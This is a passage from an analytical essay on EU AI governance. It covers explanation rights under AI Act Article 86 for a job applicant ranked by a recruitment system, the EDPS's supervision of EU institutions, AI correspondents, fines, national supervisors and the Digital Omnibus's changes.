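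If a recruiter made a decision based on the ranking, the applicant may need to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. It entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). This right applies only if the system is high-risk and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful. It does not entitle her to a new decision. Under Article 86(3), the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

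A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this right may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That seems too pessimistic for recruitment, where recruiters usually make the final choice and the GDPR right may therefore not apply.

The timing is a bigger weakness for now. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, but the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk start in December 2027. Until then, the Commission could argue that no recruitment system is legally high-risk and that Marta therefore has no right to an explanation under the article.

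Marta has one more option because her prospective employer is an EU institution. EU administrative law requires institutions to give reasons for their decisions, a duty that *Reasoned A(I)dministration* calls "a pillar of administrative law". The duty applies whether or not the institution used AI, but it is weak in recruitment because the Court of Justice held in 1996 that a selection board can generally meet it by telling candidates their marks. If the program supplies the mark, Marta would learn little from being told she scored 62 out of 100.

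### Guidance on using the laws together

The EDPS published guidance on managing AI risks in November 2025. It takes institutions through the stages of developing or buying a system and suggests technical measures for fairness, accuracy, data minimisation and security. It also treats explainability as essential to compliance. But the EDPS issued it only as data protection supervisor, not as an authority under the AI Act (National Law Review, *EDPS Publishes AI Risk Management Guidance*, 2025). The Commission could follow all of it for the job-matching application and still have AI Act duties to meet. In his June 2026 post, Cervera Navas reported that an updated version was due that summer.

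The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. According to Bertuzzi's *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (2026), an EU official said in March 2026 that the guidelines would not wait for the Digital Omnibus. In June, a first draft was still expected and a final version seemed possible by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026). An EDPB legal officer said the guidelines would cover transparency, among other areas. Because the guidelines concern the GDPR, the EU institutions will also need the EDPS to explain how far they apply under the EUDPR, and whether Article 27(4) of the AI Act extends to impact assessments carried out under the EUDPR.

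## Who should supervise AI, and how is accountability enforced?

In his May 2024 post on the EDPS's plan for AI, Cervera Navas wrote that "accountability is vain without supervision". An organisation has little reason to keep honest evidence of compliance if no authority ever asks to see it. Under his three-part plan, the institutions handle governance and risk management themselves, with the EDPS's help, and the EDPS supervises the results.

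### AI correspondents

Cervera Navas proposed a network of AI correspondents that would include experts in human rights, ethics, intellectual property and risk management alongside lawyers and engineers. He modelled it on the network of data protection officers, which dates from 2004 and held its 56th meeting in July 2025, as he wrote on the EDPS blog.

AI Act correspondents and data protection officers have jobs that look similar but very different legal positions. Parisini (2025), a member of the EDPS's AI Unit, says in the presentation *AI Act Preparedness at EDPS & EUIs* that correspondents advise colleagues on the AI Act, help with risk management and rights assessments, and keep in touch with the EDPS. The EUDPR requires every institution to appoint a data protection officer, forbids it from instructing the officer on how to do the job, and lets it dismiss the officer early only with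 the EDPS's consent. The EDPS enforces these rules. In a May 2026 speech on the EDPS website, Wiewiórowski told the European Parliament that the EDPS had found that the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency had each dismissed an officer without asking for its consent.

The AI Act doesn't mention correspondents. If a correspondent tells her director that a new recruitment tool breaks the law, the Act doesn't prevent the director from replacing her with someone more compliant. Cervera Navas reported in June 2026 that Wiewiórowski had stressed the independence of data protection officers "in practice", but correspondents are not independent even in law.

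The network has still done well for a voluntary scheme. It held its first full meeting on 27 January 2025, every EU institution has now joined, and Cervera Navas put the membership at one hundred in May 2026. With about 80 institutions, most probably have only one or two correspondents, so the mix of professions he wanted can exist across the network but hardly within a small agency. Such an agency may gain more from another of the network's purposes, organising joint purchases and standard contract terms, because it would not have to negotiate alone with a large software company.

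### Who pays?

In risk management, Cervera Navas feared the consequences of ignoring real dangers as much as he feared paralysis. He suggested common checklists and instructions so that 80 institutions would not each set a different threshold. He modelled AI budgeting on cybersecurity, where an agency that spends €20 million a year on IT would set aside the usual 10%, or €2 million, for security. The agency would make a similar calculation for AI, though he didn't say that the share should also be 10%.

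A percentage of spending is easy to budget for, but it doesn't reflect how much harm a system could do. An agency might pay €30,000 a year for a program that screens job applicants and €3 million for one that translates documents, yet the cheaper program could do more harm. The number of high-risk systems and the number of people they affect would be a better starting point.

Cervera argued in Madrid in 2023 that the public should not bear the whole cost of supervising AI, and that companies hoping to get rich by "helping humanity" (the quotation marks are his) should share it. He drew a comparison with airlines, which pay heavily for safety but treat it as a condition of being in business.

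EU legislators have since partly adopted Cervera's idea. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office can recover all its supervision and enforcement costs from a company that breaks the rules. Providers must also pay for the tests that some high-risk systems need before they go on sale. A company that follows the rules and needs no such test pays nothing, however much supervision it requires. The fee that the largest online platforms pay under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, is closer to Cervera's idea because they owe it whether or not they comply.

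Neither solution would help the EDPS much. It supervises public institutions, so a fee would only move money within the EU budget. Its funds depend on the Parliament and the Council, both of which it supervises.

### The AI Unit and the first mapping

In 2024 Cervera Navas wrote that the EDPS needed more resources to carry out the plan. That October the EDPS set up an AI Unit, a small team for some 80 institutions. According to Parisini, the unit received seven posts in the 2025 budget and three full-time staff from elsewhere in the EDPS.

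The unit first had to find out what it was supervising. Cervera Navas wrote to the institutions asking for an informal survey of prohibited practices and high-risk systems, and the correspondents helped collect the answers. The EDPS published the results in December 2025 in its *High-Risk AI Systems Mapping Report in European Institutions, Agencies and Bodies*. The mapping was one of the first exercises of its kind by any authority under the AI Act, according to EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions*.

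The institutions reported more than a hundred AI systems in use or under development. The high-risk uses were concentrated in recruitment and employment, and in the policy area covering borders, policing and justice. Generative AI was a dominant technology. EDPS (2026) also noted that the institutions increasingly rely on off-the-shelf tools, which supports Cervera Navas's demand that outside suppliers prove they comply with the AI Act.

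These figures are a minimum, because taking part was voluntary and the institutions described their own systems. Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, said he was pleased that the institutions had found no banned practices to report. That finding calls for the same caution, because an institution that misunderstood a ban, or preferred not to look closely, would also have reported none, and only an inspection could reveal this.

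The EDPS followed the mapping with *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, its strategy for 2026 and 2027, which it calls its Compass. The strategy's central aim is supervision, and the EDPS is making preparations, including procedures for complaints, fines, audits and incident reports. The strategy also describes "hybrid" systems that involve both an EU body and the member states. For example, national police forces might supply photographs to a face-matching system run by an EU agency. If the system matches the wrong person, it may be unclear whether the EDPS or a national authority should investigate, and the EDPS says such cases need legal clarification.

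### Inspections, certificates and fines

The AI Act gives the EDPS two main jobs. As market surveillance authority, it can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, restrict the use of a system or order its withdrawal. As notified body, it checks systems before use, but only those for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition or sorting people by their biometric data. In some cases the institution concerned may do the assessment itself.

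The EDPS can also fine institutions under both laws:

| | EUDPR, Article 66 | AI Act, Article 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious breaches | Up to €50,000 each, with a limit of €500,000 a year | Up to €1.5 million, for a banned practice |
| Other breaches | Up to €25,000 each, with a limit of €250,000 a year | Up to €750,000 |
| Condition | The institution has disobeyed an EDPS order | None beyond the breach itself |

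The AI Act gives the EDPS much stronger power to fine EU institutions than it had before. The EDPS can now fine an institution for a first breach, and the maximum fine for a single banned practice is thirty times the maximum for a single data protection breach. These fines are still far smaller than those for companies, which risk up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if they use a banned system.

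The limits on fines are low because an EU institution pays its fine out of public money, which goes back into the EU's general budget. A large fine would hurt the people who rely on the institution more than the officials who made the mistake. Embarrassment, or an order to stop using a system, probably works better.

In March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken data protection law, and ordered the Commission to fix this. The Commission changed its contract and technical arrangements, and the EDPS closed the case in 2025. Other institutions can now use the improved contract. The EDPS used data protection law to get this result from a very large supplier, and it could use the same approach for off-the-shelf AI.

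### National supervisors

The AI Act lets each member state choose its own AI supervisor. In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft law, the EDPB and the EDPS asked for data protection authorities to take this role in every member state. Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities* reported that the EDPB again argued for these authorities in July 2024, because they "already have experience and expertise" with AI's effects on fundamental rights. Its 2024 request was narrower and concentrated on high-risk systems, particularly those used by the police, border guards and courts.

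For many of those systems the law already points the same way. Governments must choose either the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. For everything else they have a free hand, and they have used it differently:

- Luxembourg's government proposed to put its data protection commission in charge of most AI systems. One authority would then deal with a company under both laws, which suits a small country.
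- Germany's government proposed the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy and already checks radio equipment on the market. The country's data protection authorities had asked for the role themselves, according to *AI Act*, an article on the German news site heise.
- Spain created a specialised AI agency, whose head spoke on the panel that Cervera Navas moderated in 2025. A new agency can hire for the job, but it has to build its reputation from nothing.
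- Italy divided the work between its digital agency and its cybersecurity agency, which have technical staff but are closer to the government than a data protection authority is.
- Ireland spread the work among its existing regulators, including the Data Protection Commission. A medicines regulator knows more about medical devices than any general AI authority could, but a company that sells to several sectors may face several supervisors.

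Wiewiórowski told the Parliament's working group that many early commentators took the EDPS's appointment as a hint to national governments. He said the main reason governments chose differently was the scope of "the market". That explanation is fair, because the EDPS supervises public bodies that mostly buy their AI. A national authority has to deal with companies that make lifts, toys and medical devices, and knowing how a ministry should handle personal files is little help in testing those products.

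Data protection authorities have a stronger case on independence. The Charter and the GDPR contain detailed rules protecting them from government instructions. The AI Act's requirement that its supervisors act independently is more general. CAIDP Europe's *Call for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* describes a letter to the Commission, led by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calling for independent national authorities. Independence matters most when the government uses the AI, for example to detect benefit fraud.

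A data protection authority that isn't chosen to supervise AI under the AI Act can still investigate any AI system that uses personal data, including systems the Act does not class as high-risk. It can also obtain documents companies keep under the Act if it needs them for its own work. The risk is that two authorities will reach different conclusions about the same system, or that each will wait for the other to act.

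### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties for many high-risk systems were due to start. It delayed the start to December 2027 for recruitment and the other Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and many governments were late in setting up their supervisors. According to Schröter (2026), in *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*, Wiewiórowski said he could not "be happy about the postponement" but accepted that some changes were necessary.

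The delay leaves the EDPS with inspectors and the power to fine, but few rules to enforce. It can act against an institution that uses a banned system, for example, but until December 2027 it can act only under data protection law against one whose recruitment program fails the high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power. The office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies, fine them and impose daily penalties until they comply.

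When the EDPB and the EDPS commented on the draft in January 2026, they worried that national authorities might be powerless if the AI Office failed to act, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The final law partly addresses this by letting a national authority send the office a reasoned request. The office must state within four months whether it will act. If it declines, it must give reasons, but the national authority still can't take over the case.

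They were more successful on registration. The Commission had proposed that providers who consider their system exempt from the high-risk rules should no longer have to enter it in a public database. eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the two bodies opposed this because it would make exemptions too easy to claim. The legislators kept the duty to register but shortened the form. The two bodies were less successful on AI literacy. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

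In the request closest to Cervera Navas's own work, the two bodies wanted the binding part of the law to make clear that the AI Office's role does not overlap with the EDPS's supervision of the EU institutions, according to the EDPB's *114th Plenary meeting*. The legislators put this only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law but is not binding. Article 74(9), which makes the EDPS the supervisor, remains in force, but the boundary between its role and the AI Office's is unclear. Suppose an EU agency uses a commercial chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises the maker, but the recital excludes any system "used by" an EU institution from the office's exclusive control. The sensible reading is that the AI Office supervises the maker and the EDPS supervises the agency, but the law does not say so plainly.

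The boundary matters because the AI Office is part of the Commission. If the office took over these cases, the Commission would be checking its own use of AI.

### One authority, several roles

In the Compass, the EDPS admits that it has to learn about product safety, which is outside its traditional field. It plans a "Centre of Excellence" whose staff will follow AI research and try out auditing tools. Lack of expertise is a valid objection to the EDPS as a supervisor, but it applies to every candidate. Under the AI Act, supervisors are expected to understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety, and no existing authority covered all of these. A telecoms regulator, for example, would have to learn about discrimination.

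Funding is a harder problem. In 2023 Cervera complained that data protection authorities had never had enough resources, which is also an argument against asking them to supervise AI, since they could easily neglect one job for the other. The EDPS's data protection work is growing too. In 2025 it received 23% more admissible complaints than in 2024, and legislators consulted it 145 times, an increase of almost half. Fifteen institutions asked to join its sandbox pilot, which Wiewiórowski said would help show whether the EDPS has the staff and technical means to run a full sandbox.

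The third objection is that the EDPS's roles could conflict. If it certified a face-recognition system for Frontex, the EU's border agency, and a traveller later complained that the system had mistaken her for somebody else, the EDPS would have to investigate a product it had approved. If she also complained about the use of her photograph, it would handle that complaint as data protection authority. The AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents from the market surveillance authority. The EDPS has listed itself as one of these bodies, so one part of it may have to send a formal request to another. It also uses AI itself, and the AI Act names no other market surveillance authority to check those systems.

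The EDPS responds by building on the separation it already keeps between its AI and data protection work. It has promised further safeguards between certification and market surveillance. It is also considering new internal rules on how its AI and data protection staff may cooperate and exchange confidential information. These measures should reduce the conflicts, although all the staff still answer to the same Supervisor.

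But separation also weakens the best argument for choosing a data protection authority to supervise AI, which is that its staff can use what they know about how an institution handles personal data when they examine its AI. If the AI Unit cannot freely read the data protection files, the EDPS loses part of that advantage. If the unit can read them, institutions may hesitate to ask it for advice, because what they admit could be used in a data protection investigation.
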